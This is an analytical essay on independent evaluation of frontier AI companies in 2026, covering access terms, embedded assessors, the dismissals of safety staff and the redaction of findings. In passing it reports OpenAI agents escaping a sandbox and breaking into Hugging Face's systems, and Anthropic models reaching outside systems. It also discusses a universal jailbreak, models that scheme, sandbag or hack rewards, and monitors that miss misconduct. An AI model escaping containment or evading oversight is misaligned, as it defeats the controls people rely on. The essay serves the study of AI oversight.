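Developers also influence evaluations by publishing advice on how to conduct them. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain what claim a test should support and to choose the harness accordingly. A harness is the set of tools, instructions and memory that lets a model carry out a task. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness for finding the limits of a model's ability. For comparing models, it recommends using the same harness for all of them, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. It also asks evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, sandbagging and contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers or can look them up.

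Much of this is good advice, and some of it works against OpenAI's commercial interest, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply after flattering results. Stronger harnesses and larger budgets tend to reveal more of a model's dangerous abilities, and the guidance treats avoidable underestimates as measurement errors. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to report them as a minimum.

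Other parts of the guidance leave more room for OpenAI's preferences. OpenAI wants evaluators to test its models at least once with its own coding tool, Codex, because customers are likely to use it. That is a sensible minimum for OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, which could favour models that OpenAI has trained to work with it. Running the comparison on several companies' harnesses would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of harness.

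The guidance rightly warns that giving an attacker too large a budget could exaggerate a risk, but somebody has to decide how well equipped a realistic attacker would be. In OpenAI's example, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The institute devised the attack, and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests used to judge whether it worked. The test exposed a serious weakness, but a request missing from OpenAI's list would not have counted towards the result.

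*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents OpenAI's advice as a basis for national and international standards. Its proposed reporting requirements cover the tested system, the budget, the methods and the checks on validity. They omit what access evaluators requested but did not get, and who chose the question. Reports that followed a standard copied from this list could be technically excellent without showing readers where the developer had limited the work. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the area where Apollo Research considers deeper access most urgent.

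In September 2026, OpenAI named four areas it wants assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. Constantin reports that one area is the company's safety cases (*OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it states the argument's assumptions and any remaining dangers. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the stated conditions and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants outsiders to test its safeguards, another of the four areas, with grey-box access and under realistic conditions.

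OpenAI says assessors should be able to identify risks it has missed. A safety case gives them specific claims to dispute, but the developer chooses the argument, so an assessor may spend the whole engagement checking the evidence for stated risks and never look for others. METR avoided this in its review of Anthropic's risk report, where it objected that the company had overlooked a way that harm could occur. Other assessors could do the same if their agreements allow it and they have the access to investigate.

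According to Charnock and colleagues, the AEF-1 standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A developer could meet that condition by agreeing to a narrow question and providing everything needed to answer it. Assessors would be better protected if each agreement reserved part of the time, perhaps one day in five, for questions they choose themselves, and required the developer to give written reasons for refusing any access those questions need.

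## Evaluators working inside the companies

A tester with extensive access to a finished model still cannot see how the company trained it, what staff use it for, or whether they follow the company's safety procedures. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a period, can examine internal systems, read records and question staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

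### What tests of a finished model miss

Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and train or monitor other models, often long before releasing them to customers. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise at this stage. For example, a model with hidden aims might interfere with the training of its successor. An outsider who first sees the model a week before its launch would be too late to notice this.

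How much harm such a model could do also depends on how the company runs it. The same model could pose a much greater risk at a company that lets it reach the open internet and ignores alerts than at one that isolates it and investigates every alert the same day. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same result. Records of ordinary internal work may also help evaluators assess models that recognise tests, because a model doing a routine job has less reason to suspect that someone is evaluating it.

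The argument became much less theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox (an environment meant to isolate them) during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its own models had reached other organisations' systems during testing. Tests just before a public release could not have prevented these incidents, because the models were already running inside the companies.

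Charnock and colleagues think embedded evaluators could find such weaknesses before they cause an accident. Their best evidence is METR's stay at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed in its monitoring of its agents. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is still unknown whether embedding makes accidents rarer, because only a few evaluators have been embedded, and only for short periods.

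Working on site also doesn't guarantee good access. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site did make it easier to ask how staff had compiled the data and to request a fuller set of transcripts.

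### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and promised an ongoing arrangement. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without going as far.

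There is no agreed standard for what employee-like access includes. Charnock and colleagues propose comparing the evaluator with an employee who does similar risk assessments, or with a senior alignment researcher (someone who works on making models pursue the goals their developers intend). These employees can typically use internal models and training environments, look at monitoring systems, and read agents' logs and incident reports. They can also talk to colleagues, attend meetings and follow internal messages.

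This definition is narrower than it may sound, since few employees can open everything. An evaluator studying a training run would not be entitled to see payroll records or customer contracts. The definition is also fairly easy to apply. If an alignment researcher can read a log and the evaluator cannot, the developer has not met the definition and should explain why. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator.

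Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### OpenAI's four pilots

The pilots OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 go further than the external testing it described a year earlier. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the four assessors may see early versions of models and, depending on what each evaluation needs, some source code, training data and monitoring systems.

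| Assessor | Question studied | Systems and records opened | Size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | In the first stage: selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months |
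| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | What misbehaviour OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts of training and tests, monitoring records | First of two planned assessments |
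| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal about problems in training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Continuing collaboration |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the reward in a way they did not intend, for instance by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem.

Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims need different evidence. A model might never have misbehaved during internal use even though its training rewarded deception, and a company with poor monitoring might miss an attempt and believe that none had happened.

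METR has a narrower subject but considerable freedom within it. It can set its own priorities for the training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. Transluce will study OpenAI's tests. A model's good score on the tests for deception means little if they miss obvious cases.

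Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it sets for them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots mainly address alignment and partly cover monitoring, with more to follow. None of the four published questions focuses on permissions and containment, although agents escaping their sandbox made the Hugging Face attack possible.

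#### Staff, conversations and disputes

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest when approving them for the pilot. Nuclear inspection offers a respectable precedent, since states must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could also use a security check to keep out an evaluator known for harsh reports. Doing so unnoticed would be harder if the company had to give the evaluator's organisation a reason for each refusal and the organisation could publish the number of refusals.

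The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo Research can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

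The confirmation rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. It is most restrictive when no other record exists. Suppose an engineer says her manager told the team to ignore a certain kind of alert. If the manager said this in conversation, there will be no log to prove it, and Apollo Research could not report it unless the company agreed it was true.

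Transluce can take a dispute about access or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the usual route fails, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. But the committee is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so Transluce has no outside body to appeal to. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to a government body when a company's own channels fail.

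### Complaints about narrow access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics concluded that the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' "very narrow scopes" and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

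Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. This access may be the biggest difference between an assessor and an employee. Engineers' messages often describe how a system failed and what they did about it, whereas formal documents describe how it should work. An evaluator who could search the messages might find problems that nobody had thought to mention in an interview.

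OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

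OpenAI's caution about Slack is easier to defend than its rule about approved contacts. Messages can contain customers' information, personnel matters and secrets unrelated to the assessment, and engineers might write less candidly if they knew outsiders were reading. OpenAI could limit both problems by opening only the channels in which staff discuss the systems under review. A list of approved contacts protects secrets, but it also lets the company choose whom assessors talk to, and even assessors who can ask for more names may not know whom to ask for.

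Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors and let them study important questions. But he thought the terms clearly did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate set of commitments, and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating, though he hoped the pilots would lead to something better.

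By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definite result with such limited access.

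If Meinke is right, the restriction matters a lot, because showing that training did not encourage subversion requires evidence from every part of training that might have done so. A clean result from one part would support only a claim about that part. The original terms made this disagreement possible by offering "selected" models and "relevant" data without making clear who would decide what was relevant.

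The dispute also provides some evidence about Apollo Research's independence. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and it then criticised its host publicly with most of the pilot still ahead. It could do so partly because it had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls an essential part of the pilot. An assessor without that right might have had to wait months to raise its criticism in the final report, or say nothing.

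### The dismissal of three safety employees

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

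OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Journal* reported on the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

On 8 October the former employees published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to the technology publication *The Information* concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

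Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her over an accusation that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies, and called the conduct a significant breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the three accuse OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, which the company denied. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations,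 but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the former employees are the only source for what managers told them. Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR more than the company permits, and a company that wants to remove a troublesome employee can use a real breach as a pretext. The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but OpenAI continued that work and named METR as an assessor in November. Korbak nevertheless saw the pilots as a quiet retreat from what he called Altman's "awkward overpromise".

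Employees who watched this happen may become more cautious whichever account is true. If Korbak broke a clear rule, his colleagues can follow it. But if they can't tell what the rule was, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without discussing the three cases, by publishing what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish honest answers.

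OpenAI's existing policy on raising concerns does not clearly cover staff conversations with embedded evaluators. The policy confirms that staff may report to government agencies, and OpenAI also runs a hotline for anonymous reports, but an embedded evaluator is neither. The policy also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and much of what an evaluator needs to know about training or monitoring could count as a trade secret.

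The list of approved contacts may reassure the people on it, who know that the company wants them to talk. It leaves other employees more exposed, because if they approach Apollo Research, they cannot discuss a concern in any depth until OpenAI knows about the conversation.

These effects add up quickly. In a hypothetical company, ten employees know about a serious fault in its monitoring, and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator.

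| Situation | Chance that the evaluator hears of the fault |
|---|---|
| All ten can talk freely | 65% |
| Only three are approved, and the others stay silent | 27% |
| All ten can talk, but fear halves each person's chance | 40% |
| Only three are approved, and fear halves their chance | 14% |

Real colleagues influence one another, so these chances would probably be lower if a whole team decided to keep quiet. The evaluator could still discover the fault from records or tests. But if staff said nothing, the evaluator could not tell whether they had nothing to report or were afraid to speak.

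### What closeness costs

Evaluators who work inside a company can compare what people tell them with what they see. They can follow up on an odd answer the same day, and may overhear something that leads to a better question. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell evaluators more in informal conversation than through official channels, including concerns they have not raised with management.

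The evaluators also depend on the company, which issues their badges and laptops, arranges their interviews and can remove their access. As with remote testing, the developer can tell from logs of their activity what they suspect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also supervise visitors in person and screen material before it leaves the building.

Personal ties may be harder to manage. After four months, an evaluator knows which engineer a harsh finding would embarrass, and may need that engineer's help the next morning. The two may have become friends or begun to think about working together. Nobody has measured how months of sharing an office affect AI evaluators, but given how little it took to sway the auditors Moore and colleagues studied, it would be surprising if there were no effect.

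Evaluators may also start to think like their hosts, even if they neither like nor fear anyone at the company. Someone who spends weeks with a monitoring team could learn to judge its work by the team's own target, such as reviewing 90% of agents' actions, and stop asking whether the agents should be able to take the other 10% unwatched. A visitor who knew less might have asked that on the first day.

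Embedding evaluators therefore seems most useful for questions they can answer only from inside the company, such as whether staff act on alerts or what a training run rewarded. For questions that outsiders can study on a released model, the extra evidence may not justify the extra dependence. For example, testing how easily customers can get past a chatbot's safeguards doesn't usually require working inside the company.

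### Contract terms that would protect evaluators

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree in advance on access rights, security, independence and legal protection. A guaranteed minimum of access would matter most to an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator could then ask for an awkward document without relying on the developer's goodwill. In Apollo Research's case, a contract that named the models and stages of training it covered would have let both sides check the complaint against its terms.

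They also recommend that assessments run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce have fixed lengths, so a developer that wanted to hide something could delay it until the evaluators left. Continuous assessment would remove that option, but it would give evaluators and staff more time to develop personal ties and shared assumptions, which makes other safeguards more important.

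Cooling-off periods are one such safeguard, but their value depends on which jobs they cover. Charnock and colleagues discuss them mainly as a way to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. That protects the developer but doesn't address evaluators who hope to work for the company they are assessing. American banking law addresses this second problem: for one year, it bars certain senior examiners from paid work for a bank they have supervised. The waiting periods in OpenAI's pilots would best protect an evaluator's independence if they covered jobs at OpenAI itself.

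Rotation would limit personal ties without requiring anyone to predict where an evaluator might work next. But newcomers need time to learn complicated systems, and a team that left all at once would take its knowledge with it. Staggered rotation would reduce the loss. If a team of six replaced two people every four months, each person would spend a year inside the company, and four experienced members would remain at every change. Colleagues at the evaluation organisation who had never worked on site could also review the team's conclusions, since they would be more likely to question an assumption that everyone in the building shared.

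None of these terms would help much if the developer could end the assessment as soon as it went badly. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let developers withdraw before publication, which might persuade nervous companies to take part. But evaluators who knew that one unwelcome finding could end the project would have a strong reason to leave the most difficult questions until last. A notice period, during which they kept their access and could finish work already under way, would weaken that threat.

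## Who decides what is published

Evaluators can tell the public only what the company lets them report, however much they see inside it. Developers control publication in several ways, some of which mislead readers much more than others.

### Powers over a report

A developer with a right of approval can block a whole report. Readers cannot tell a blocked report from one that was never written, so a series of mild reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

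A right to redact is narrower than a right to block publication. The developer removes confidential facts, and readers get the conclusion with some of its evidence missing. The remaining evidence may still be a fair sample if the developer removed those facts because they were secret, but it will look too reassuring if the developer removed them because they were embarrassing. Readers can't tell from the redactions which reason applied.

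Editorial control is the power to decide a report's conclusions and wording. If the developer has it, readers should treat the report as the developer's own statement, even if the evaluator's name is on the cover. Heavy redaction can have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 attempts at misconduct, and the developer removes both numbers as confidential. The evaluator can still write that the system missed "some" attempts, but readers can't tell whether it missed a few or most of them.

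Developers may also ask for a delay so that they can fix a weakness before attackers read about it. This is often reasonable, and a fixed delay only postpones publication. But timing matters because companies replace AI models quickly. If a model were replaced after four months, a delay of 90 days, the usual limit in OpenAI's security bounty, would take up three-quarters of its time on the market. If the delay lasts until the developer considers the weakness fixed, the developer can block publication indefinitely.

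A company may have the right to withdraw from an assessment without anyone outside knowing that it took part. This can mislead readers more than redaction does, because they can't tell from a report on the remaining companies that one withdrew.

### What the agreements allow

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give it the right to approve what testers publish. The clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its answer. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

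Results from unreleased models stay confidential, and a version counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. Findings about an early checkpoint can therefore stay secret after the finished model goes on sale. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. Under that wording, a tester who found a flaw in a checkpoint could try to reproduce it on the public version and publish the result. If the flaw no longer appeared there, readers might never learn that it had existed.

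Anthropic's terms with METR changed during 2026. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. They reported that Anthropic had removed nothing and that its comments had led to minor changes but had not altered any conclusion. They expected future terms to be different, and those for METR's next assessment were.

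| Agreement | What the developer can stop or remove | What the evaluator may tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Any publication it has not approved in writing; outputs of unreleased models | Only what OpenAI permits, because the terms are themselves confidential |
| METR's review of Anthropic, October 2026 | The whole review or any part of it | METR disclosed the veto and the absence of redactions |
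| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Non-public information, at OpenAI's request; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
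| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Refusals to confirm, and the conditions and limits of the work |

Transluce has editorial control over its report, so OpenAI cannot rewrite the conclusions. But Transluce cannot publish results from internal-only models, which is a severe restriction. It will have access to at least one such model, and the case for working inside companies rests largely on the risks that models pose before release. If that model proved more deceptive than any model on sale, Transluce could tell the board committee that receives its unredacted findings, but not the public.

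A lack of redactions can be a poor sign of openness, because a developer can easily leave a review intact if the reviewer has seen few secrets. The two METR agreements illustrate this. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted far more in November, when METR had seen much more information.

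### Negotiations over the right to publish

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised deeper access in September 2026, they also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quoted two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

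These positions do not necessarily conflict, since a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still insist on removing facts. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources told Reuters that the parties were discussing whether company employees should observe embedded teams at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at more than one company at once.

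If the second measure applied to individuals, METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer, and none could publish a comparison based on inside knowledge of several developers.

The sources were anonymous and described private talks that were still changing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that the talks had involved editorial restrictions until October, and that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

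Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

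METR had said earlier in the year that it wanted to end such vetoes, so this was a gain for METR, but other evaluators may not share it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. If Anthropic still approves newcomers' reports, an evaluator without METR's reputation may have to accept the kind of veto that METR no longer faces. Readers would need to know which terms applied to each report before giving two reports equal weight.

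### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first major result of this deeper access. It had examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research and development. If a company's models help it build better models, dangerous capabilities could arrive much sooner than past progress would suggest.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied the company's internal records of benchmark results, computing used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

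METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the estimate was the judgement of most of the METR staff involved, so some who had seen the evidence may have disagreed.

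Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depended on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

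METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

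Outsiders can run benchmarks on Anthropic's released models and estimate for themselves how fast scores are rising. They have much less chance of checking the 80% figure, because they would need information from inside the company to separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring more people and buying more computing power.

Many readers accepted the conclusion anyway. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. He highlighted METR's statement that it had seen no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on this point.

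Readers' trust may be justified, but they are trusting METR's judgement more than evidence they have seen. That makes METR's conflicts of interest, including one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, more important.

Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the estimate is also weak evidence of how it would treat a damaging one. A doubling will alarm people who worry about runaway AI progress, but it may attract investors. Reuters had reported in October that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

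### The August risk report

Developers also redact their own safety reports, and an evaluator who has read the private version can tell readers whether the public one gives a fair impression. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the public version of an Anthropic report that METR examined earlier in 2026 omitted five passages. Such differences can matter a great deal, as they did with the risk report Anthropic published in August.

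In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with that indicator, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two, or that Anthropic thought the true value might be higher.

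METR published its review of this part of the August report alongside the assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This was their important disagreement, and METR was able to publish it.

Even readers who could not see the private report therefore learned from the review that a well-informed outsider accepted the company's main conclusion but doubted that the company was still below its own warning line. METR wrote that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

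### The developers' case for secrecy

Anthropic says it keeps some safety evidence private because malicious people could use part of it and because other parts, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Developers have a strong reason to withhold details when a report would describe a working attack. If METR found a way for an AI agent to avoid a company's monitoring, publishing the method before the company had fixed the weakness would make misuse easier. Readers can still learn that the monitoring failed, and how seriously, without learning how to repeat the attack.

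Withholding details from rivals may also serve safety. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help less careful companies do the same. It would also be odd for Anthropic to publish one when Amodei had publicly called for companies to slow down. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction.

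The facts a company most wants to protect may also be the ones that show the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if a company uses twice as much computing power as last year and its models improve twice as fast, the extra computing might explain most of the gain. If computing and staff stayed the same, AI assistance would be a much more likely explanation. Anyone judging the risk therefore needs the computing and staffing figures, which a competitor would also want.

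Secrecy also hinders safety research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private exchanges between competitors difficult. Detailed evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards, and would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

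Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, but she wants outsiders to have to trust evaluators as little as possible. They would need to believe that evaluators are not lying, but could form their own view of difficult scientific questions. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers would have gained more from seeing it than if it had pointed clearly one way.

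Both arguments can be right about different kinds of information. Publishing how a company investigates alerts could help every developer and would reveal little about how to train a stronger model, whereas publishing a training recipe would reveal much more about that, with less benefit to the public. A general right to redact "any non-public information" covers both, and lets the company decide when its commercial interest outweighs the public's.

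### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

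Anthropic deserves credit for that admission, but its reasons do not fully justify the refusal. The danger of helping rivals is a reason to keep the evidence from them, but a much weaker reason to keep it from legislators, who do not train AI models, unless the company expects legislators to leak it. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication but arguing that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to the committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

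The exchange also shows that the protection METR had negotiated was limited. Anthropic's promise of deep access covered the evaluators it had chosen but gave no one else a right to check their work. Even with a confidential copy, members of Parliament might not be able to settle much, since they would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous.

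### What disclosing the limits can restore

Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to publish the conditions and limits it worked under, including refused access and redactions. In November, METR had this right in part. It could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

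This disclosure lets readers adjust their confidence in each claim. A conclusion based on published benchmarks deserves different treatment from one based on a confidential document, even if the evaluator is equally sure of both. Without the disclosure, readers of the November assessment might have assumed that METR relied only on the public evidence, and wondered why it drew such a strong conclusion.

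Disclosure can also lead to further scrutiny. Byrne could ask for the missing evidence because METR had told the public it existed. A developer that expects such questions has a reason to redact less, or at least to prepare a better explanation.

Developers can also disclose how they responded to outside assessors. After assessors reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Readers could then judge those reasons themselves.

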